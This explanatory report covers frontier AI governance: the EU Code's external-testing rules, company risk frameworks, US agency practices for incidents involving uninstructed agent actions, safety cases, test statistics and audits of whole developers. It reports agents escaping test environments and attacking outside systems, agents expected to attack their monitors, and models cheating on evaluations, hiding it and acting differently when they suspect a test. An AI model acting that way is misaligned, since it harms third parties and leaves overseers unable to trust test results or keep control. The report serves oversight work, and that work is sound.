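The Code requires independent external evaluators to test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and secure systems of their own. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and free to reach their own conclusions. An earlier draft named the AI Office as one possible tester before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. In the final text, the developer appoints the evaluators.

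A developer can skip external evaluation in two cases, one of which is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant short tests, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no known difference between them that is likely to raise the risk materially. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

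This exemption could cover a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, but it would not cover a successor that is clearly better at breaking into computers. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and lists it among those that focus the Code on the frontier. The exemption is reasonable for abilities that short tests measure well. It is riskier for behaviour, because a model could score no higher than its predecessor and still be more inclined to act outside its task. Such a difference would rule out the exemption only if it were known or reasonably foreseeable.

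The other exception applies when the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If evaluators are scarce, a powerful model could therefore go without outside evaluation, and the developer would not have breached the Code. The developer must at least justify either exception in its Model Report.

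After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

### How company frameworks differ

Under OpenAI's framework, the company will not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

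OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports. OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause has some logic, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But if every developer had such a clause, a single careless release could lead them all to lower their standards.

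Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers OpenAI's legal duties in the EU and California. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal use in which a model might get round human oversight.

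Other developers' frameworks vary. Google DeepMind's 2024 version, which the company called exploratory, listed abilities to test for and safeguards that might follow. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that two company frameworks did not mention internal or external audits, and it found no public framework for some developers. METR (2025) has put a template in the public domain for developers to adapt, and its headings closely follow the EU Code. The Code is also used as a benchmark outside Europe. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares it with the practices of eight developers, three of them Chinese.

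China has a voluntary framework specifically for frontier risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, manipulation and loss of control. The framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Between the two lines, a developer strengthens safeguards and controls deployment. Beyond the red line, it suspends development, deployment or both.

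The laboratory tested models from several companies against the framework that year. It found none that had crossed a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The framework deals with much graver dangers than China's numerical pass marks for chatbot answers do, and it leaves more to judgement.

| Document | Thresholds | Outside testing | Halting |
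|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Each company sets its own | Companies consider it "as appropriate" | No development or deployment if risks cannot stay below the thresholds |
| EU Code, 2025 | Each company sets and justifies measurable tiers for four named risks | Required, with two exceptions | No development, release or use unless the company finds the risks acceptable |
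| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | High and Critical levels, defined by OpenAI | When OpenAI judges that a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available | No release at High until safeguards suffice; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Shanghai framework, 2025 | Yellow and red lines for each type of risk | Voluntary; the laboratory tested other developers' models | Suspend development or deployment beyond a red line |

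### Guidance for training and testing

Most of these documents set their main checkpoint at release. In 2026, however, AI agents caused real intrusions while developers were still training or evaluating them, and three sets of guidance published that autumn cover the period before release.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices on what they call SI control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. National Law Review points out that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. An action counts as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction, for example in a web page the agent reads. A near-miss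 is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

| Stage | The ten practices | What this could mean for a cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation. | Let the agent reach only approved addresses, and practise shutting it down |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and protect the monitors. | Plant decoys that raise an alarm if the agent leaves its test area |
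| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the unwanted activity. | Save the logs, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords the agent obtained |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Warn every organisation whose systems the agent used, even if it was not the final target |

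The agencies expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings, and to attack the monitors. Operators should therefore keep agents away from the logs and treat the agents' output as a possible attack on the monitoring system. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have independent outsiders assess their controls and monitoring. Operators should start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. ExecutiveGov traces the practices to existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents and to CAISSI's experience running secure model tests.

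Britain's AI Security Institute had set out its own priorities four days earlier. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several ways of managing its risks, especially since some dangers now emerge during development. The institute calls for new technical practices and controls for that stage. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes them as a response to gaps in training and evaluation. The institute wants to develop them with companies and other technical bodies so that they can later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to make them mandatory.

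The AI Security Institute introduced such controls after agents with internet access took action against real people outside their task during one of its cyber tests. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute could then resume most of its evaluation work.

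OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November divides a model's progress through the company into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and gives frontier training environments no live internet access. During internal deployment, employees may connect the model to the web, Slack and the company's code, and OpenAI depends more on monitoring the model and testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. External deployment adds the problem of misuse by large numbers of people.

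*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a control room that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own off switches.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires the company to explain why its safety measures are enough, and a reviewer can challenge each part of that argument.

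In the hospital example, the main claim might be that training the model will not lead to an attack on outside computers. Supporting claims could be that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the model in time. The developer would back these claims with penetration tests, trials of the monitors and timed shutdown drills. The case should also cover failures that could defeat several protections at once, such as an agent that escapes its test environment and then disables the monitor.

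A September incident at OpenAI shows why one protection is not enough. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet, which would have disproved the claim that it was isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had originally breached Hugging Face's systems. Both results support the claim about monitoring, though the replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI already knew what kind of attack to look for.

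OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says new abilities make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The company still wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents.

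Outsiders have begun to examine parts of this argument. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Evidence against any of these claims would weaken the argument, even without an agreed numerical limit on the overall risk.

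### Which breaches could an outsider find?

Requirements that set a deadline or call for a document are the easiest to check. The AI Office can see whether a Model Report arrived on time, contains the required samples and, if no outsider tested the model, explains why. It can also check whether an incident report met its two-day or five-day deadline, once it knows when the developer learned that its model was involved. Members of the public can check far less, because the full reports go to the AI Office. Evaluators can tell whether a developer delayed their findings by more than 30 business days.

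Requirements for "state-of-the-art" testing and "adequate" access are more open to dispute. An expert could fairly object if a developer gave its model one attempt at a hacking task when real attackers would give it hundreds. But specialists may disagree about how much effort to draw out a model's abilities is enough, and the answer changes as methods improve.

The developer mostly decides how much risk is acceptable, as under ISO/IEC 42001, although the EU Code also requires the developer to justify its criteria to the AI Office. An outsider can measure even less under OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" standard or the American agencies' test of whether leaders are satisfied.

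A company's own threshold becomes a useful test once the company defines it precisely in writing. If a model reaches the threshold and the company releases it without the promised safeguards, an outsider with the test results can show that the company broke its own rule. A company could avoid breaking the rule by raising the threshold first. The Code makes such a change harder to hide because companies send the AI Office each updated framework with a list of changes and the reasons for them.

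In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends some of this vagueness. He compares if-then commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases, tries out and improves. Rigorous evidence about a dangerous ability may be impossible to get before a model has that ability, and mature risk management could take decades. He suggests critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions.

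This argument was strong when the dangers were mostly hypothetical. It is weaker for cyber risk after the Hugging Face breach, because developers can now use real incidents to write more exact thresholds. It remains more persuasive for biological weapons, since nobody can safely test the full path from a model's advice to an attack.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers share their thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Competitors could compare their models by perplexity, but they would need other tests to find out whether a model with a given score makes an attack on a hospital more likely. OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to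 prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

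## How does an outside body test a model, and what can the result show?

To learn whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, someone has to test it. Outside tests can show quite convincingly that a model has an ability, but ruling one out is much harder because a better test might have revealed it.

### From agreement to publication

Government testing before release starts with a voluntary agreement. *The New Standard* (McCann, 2026) describes the agreements Microsoft made in May 2026 with the American and British government institutes. Microsoft is working with CAISSI (then CAISI) to refine ways to provoke unexpected behaviour and find routes to misuse, and with the AI Security Institute to study high-risk abilities and the safeguards meant to contain them. The two institutes also test models together, as they did with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024,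 according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

The agreement has to protect both sides' secrets. The AI Security Institute gives each developer and each test a code name and lets only listed staff see the details. It also wants developers to guarantee they will not log its test questions, since a developer that kept them could train a later model on them, even by accident.

The institute then asks for access to the version the public will use and to a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to switch off safeguards and to train the model further, as a determined attacker might. AI Security Institute staff had disabled the developers' cyber filters before the July incident in which test agents acted against real people. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers received early versions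 of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. Early versions give testers more time, but the results apply to the released model only if the two are similar enough. In 2024 the British institute had no settled way to judge whether they were.

Testers choose most of their tasks before the model arrives. The AI Security Institute writes down its methods, scoring rules, points of comparison and a draft report in advance, a practice called preregistration. For computer security, it uses "capture the flag" tasks, where the model must find a hidden item in a target computer, and ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define exactly which ability they want to measure and to inspect test items by hand.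 The network's ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU.

Under a scheme that the British institute piloted in 2024, a worrying result in quick tests triggers slower ones.

| Tier | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2 | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
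| 3 | Full expert red teaming, sometimes a study of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

A developer's release date may leave no time for the slower tiers of testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. By the institute's estimate, four days leaves time for little beyond automated tests.

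Once testers have the model, they begin elicitation. They improve the instructions and add tools, and they may also keep the best of several answers or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

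Elicitation can also inflate a score. If testers adjust their instructions until the model does well on certain questions, then report the score on those same questions, the score partly reflects those adjustments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends three separate sets of items. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final result.

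Testers run a small trial to catch faults before the full test. In the full test, the model attempts each task several times because it may succeed once and fail the next time. A computer can easily check whether the model found a flag, which is a piece of text hidden in a hacking exercise. For open questions, another model often grades the answers against a detailed marking scheme, and testers compare a sample of its grades with those of human experts.

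A comparison with people helps readers interpret the score. On the AI Security Institute's private question sets, the expert baseline is 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology, so a model that answered half the biology questions correctly would beat the expert baseline. Comparisons are weaker for long tasks. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its narrower cyber tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six of these tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for them.

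The institute aims to report to the developer before release, while the developer can still strengthen safeguards. OpenAI says it improved its systems as a result of the two government institutes' work on capabilities and biological safeguards.

The terms of access can limit what an outside tester publishes. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

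### What should a test report disclose?

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators first state what claim they are testing, because the claim determines the right harness. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, manages its memory and retries failed actions. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness a capable user reasonably would. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. A test of safeguards should match the skill and resources of the attacker the safeguards are meant to stop.

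The playbook lists six things a report should disclose, subject to security and confidentiality. The table applies them to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a short post about an Anthropic model. The post appeared in April 2026, before the playbook. The institute describes the range in more detail in a separate paper.

| What to disclose | What the post contains |
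|---|---|
| The claim | The model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access |
| The tasks | A simulated company network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover |
| The system tested | The model's name, but no reasoning setting or harness |
| The budget | Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), but no cost per success |
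| The elicitation | The testers directed the model to attack and gave it network access; results were still improving at the budget limit |
| Validity checks | Differences from real networks, such as the lack of active defenders, but no check for cheating |

These disclosures would help a reader judge almost any test, but OpenAI also has an interest in how outsiders test its models. It asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own software for coding agents. This request has a good technical reason, since testers who use a weaker setup than ordinary customers may underestimate the model. But independent evaluators still need the freedom to use other harnesses. The playbook also leaves open how to test for misalignment.

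### Three successes in ten attempts

Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to estimate Claude Mythos Preview's success rate very precisely.

A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. It includes every true success rate *p* that satisfies this condition:

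|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and true rates, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. For 30 successes in 100, the interval would narrow to about 22 to 40 percent, but the institute would have had to run ten times as many attempts.

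Even if the true success rate were at the low end, 11 percent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The interval for the newer version runs from about 31 to 83 percent and overlaps widely with the first. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are equal, so it is better to compare the results directly. If the versions were equally able and succeeded in nine of their combined twenty attempts, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The first range alone is therefore weak evidence of improvement. A second range provides better evidence, because the newer version completed it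 in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version could not complete it.

Safety claims often depend on a series of tests without a failure. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives the "rule of three". After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A rate just under that limit could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

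The limit applies only to the conditions tested. Ten runs on each of 30 questions provide less evidence than one run on each of 300 different questions. If every question came from an ordinary user, the result would show little about how well a filter stops an attacker who keeps looking for its weak point.

### How a score can mislead

Better statistics cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR scored cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then calculated the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete half the time. The model cheated on one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

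| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The standard method may underrate a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting the cheating attempts as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

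Cheating is also common in security tests. Every model that the AI Security Institute checked for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Testers therefore need to monitor what a model does during a test as well as record whether it succeeds.

Faulty test items can instead lower a score. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, covering the 138 problems (27.6 percent of the set) that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 percent of those, or about one in six of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some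 of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. Similar faults turn up in safety tests. The AI Security Institute found refusals and tool-use faults when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own agent tests.

Testers may also stop a model too soon. OpenAI points out that performance on the cyber ranges run by Britain's AI Security Institute improved by up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The institute's *More compute, more capability* examined the problem more widely, and The Decoder reports gains of up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks. The institute still limits its narrower cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. The low limit is reasonable for tracking a trend but could mislead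 someone who wants to know what a well-funded attacker can do.

The hardest problem to correct is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, showing little sign of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. But in 52 percent of these samples, and in none of the control samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. Its good behaviour may therefore have been partly a response to the test.

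A model's reasoning doesn't always reveal such suspicions. Krywko describes an experiment in which the research group Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the model appeared to be talking to. Models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer showed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not help to anticipate new problems. Evaluators could use both tests and samples, since the samples would at least show whether a model's everyday behaviour matches its test results.

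METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR would be more concerned if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Can a test support a certificate?

The AI Security Institute expressed its doubts about certification in October 2024. Evaluators have since gained better tools and more guidance, but many were still cautious in 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is hard to ensure results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less certain as testers move from single models to systems of several agents. Conrad Stosz of Transluce saw no single answer to whether current evaluations are sufficient,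 but he counted them among the industry's best evidence on safety.

Developers, too, make fairly modest claims about outside tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says the tests may help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes them as a way to confirm claims or add evidence.

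A certificate with a narrower scope is easier to defend. A hair dryer's mark covers the hazards named in a standard, and nobody takes it as proof that the dryer is harmless. AI tests can also rule out specific claims. One completed attack on the range, if the model did not cheat, disproves the claim that Mythos Preview can't carry out a long attack by itself. Runs without failures can support a claim such as "this filter misses fewer than 1 percent of requests of this kind". Mallen himself thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal.

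Claims that a model lacks an ability need more support. In November 2024, the AI Security Institute published a template for the part of a safety case that argues a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind such arguments. For example, a developer would have to show that it had considered the relevant threats, that its substitute tasks were valid and that its elicitation was adequate. Regulators would halt development if the justification fell short. The paper concedes that nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions well, so the rule could have stopped much development at once. A certifier could apply the idea less drastically by listing the assumptions in the certificate's scope and refusing any claim that depended on an unsupported one.

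The scope would also have to name the exact version tested and its tools, safeguards and budget. A certificate issued in April 2026 stating that Mythos Preview could not complete the second cyber range would have been out of date within weeks, when a newer version of the same model completed it.

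## How is an audit of a whole developer designed?

A model test covers one version of one system. The developer may be running many others, including unreleased models that only its own staff use, and outsiders who test the public product learn little about those. Some researchers therefore want auditors to examine the company as well as its models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing a whole developer. Auditors would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would require deep but secure access to information the company does not publish. The plan concentrates on companies that keep their model weights private, since open models raise different problems of access. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce,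 which conduct outside assessments and could gain work if developers adopted the plan.

### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about the part of a company they examined and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may check the well-guarded flagship product and miss an internal tool with much broader permissions. The developer may change the system after the audit, for example by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. Combining parts that are each safe may also create a danger. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when software chains many of its actions. A company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor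 tested.

To avoid these errors, the auditor examines the company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance. The models and systems include those in development or internal use as well as released products. The auditor checks the hardware because a large amount of unexplained computing may point to a training run the auditor doesn't know about. Governance covers who makes safety decisions, how the company handles incidents and whether staff cut corners. Examining it also helps the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents, since the people who wrote them may have been under pressure to meet a release date.

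The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would leave out broad social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI for analysis.

Brundage and colleagues base their case for auditing the whole developer rather than just its products partly on the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they cite as a warning about excessive self-certification, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. They acknowledge a serious gap in their plan, which is that nobody has yet agreed on sufficiently detailed audit criteria for frontier AI. Auditors can already check whether a company did what it said it did, but they will find it harder to judge whether that was enough.

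### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much readers must take on trust for an audit's conclusion to hold. It does not rate the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues give the rough cost estimates below "with very high uncertainty". The dates are also their estimates, as of January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume significant investment soon afterwards.

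| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with filters on or off; selected documents and staff | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs, computing records, safety cases, decision records and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
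| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, any process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections of hardware at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It gives little information about the company beyond the audited system. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

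At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they received is the one in use. This can expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but the auditor must still assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

An AAL-3 audit covers all the company's activities and should expose most concealment. It relies on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent. AAL-4 is for situations in which even those assumptions are too risky. It draws on the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day support a safety agreement between the United States and China.

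They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. This is a practical starting point, because in January they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. But it means even a successful audit of a leading developer would, for now, offer little protection against deliberate fraud.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for biological risk before internal use. To verify this, an auditor needs a complete list of models and, for each model, proof of an adequate test and the date staff first used it. The auditor would get very different evidence at each of the four levels.

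At AAL-1, the auditor would ask one model biology questions, read the company's test report and interview a few key employees. The company would provide a list of its other models and a written statement that it had tested them all. If the company left an untested model off the list, the auditor probably wouldn't find out.

At AAL-2, the auditor could pick models from the list, rerun some of the biology tests and compare the test logs with the dates of first use. They could also look inside a model for signs that it had deliberately underperformed. These checks would catch a team that often tested late, but they could easily miss a rare failure. If the company listed 40 models and had failed to test two of them, an auditor who picked 10 at random would miss both about 56 percent of the time (30/40 × 29/39). With a sample of 20, the chance falls to about 24 percent. A sample of any size would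 miss a model that isn't on the list.

At AAL-3, the auditor could build a list independently. They would compare the company's computing power with the training and use it has declared, and investigate any large amount left unaccounted for. They would also watch decisions about internal use as they happened, so the company could not easily backdate a test. A small amount of extra training in biology might still be too small for the monitoring to record. The company could also defeat the check by tampering with the monitoring system.

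At AAL-4, several audit teams would work separately, make unannounced visits and check the hardware for tampering. Employees could earn a reward for reporting undeclared computing. These measures would make it difficult to hide even a fairly small training run, though a completely new method of evasion might still succeed.

A hospital that mainly worries about carelessness might reasonably accept an AAL-2 audit of this claim, but a rival government that expects the company to cheat would have good reason to reject it.

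### What access do auditors need?

AI researchers usually classify access to a model by how much of its internals an outsider can see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, define three levels on behalf of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security institute. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and sees only the answers, as an ordinary customer does. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the scores a model gives to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

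An evaluator with black-box access may still receive a version of the model without safeguards. But an evaluator with access to the weights can check more deeply, by studying the model's internal activity or training it further.

An auditor of the whole company also needs to read documents and interview staff. Decision logs record who approved a release and what they knew, and incident reports describe what went wrong earlier. Staff can explain how they really make decisions, and may mention a problem the auditor had not thought to ask about.

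### Protecting secrets on both sides

Deep access creates real dangers. The RUSI taskforce, which consulted 39 experts and had Google's support, identified seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues describe the resulting deadlock, in which developers restrict access because they fear these risks, and evaluators then lack the information they need. Privacy law can also limit access to training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material. Developers may also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will carry secrets to a competitor.

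The taskforce proposes matching the protection to the access evaluators receive. They should get only what they need, for a limited time, and both evaluators and developers should assume a breach will happen and plan for it. The taskforce also assigns each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both, so that neither can assume the other has dealt with it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops it provides. For the most sensitive material, the company could use a "clean team", as firms do when they negotiate a merger. Its members see the secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The auditor could also divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Contracts and professional penalties would deter leaks.

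Auditors have secrets too, especially their test questions, so a secure test environment should also stop the developer from watching. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip where the auditor's tests can run on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

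These measures make it easier to show an auditor a secret, but they don't settle what the auditor may tell the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, explains that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence of a risk. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, but would give the public only a summary or redacted version. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. This would let the auditor warn readers without revealing a secret.

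### Keeping the conclusion up to date

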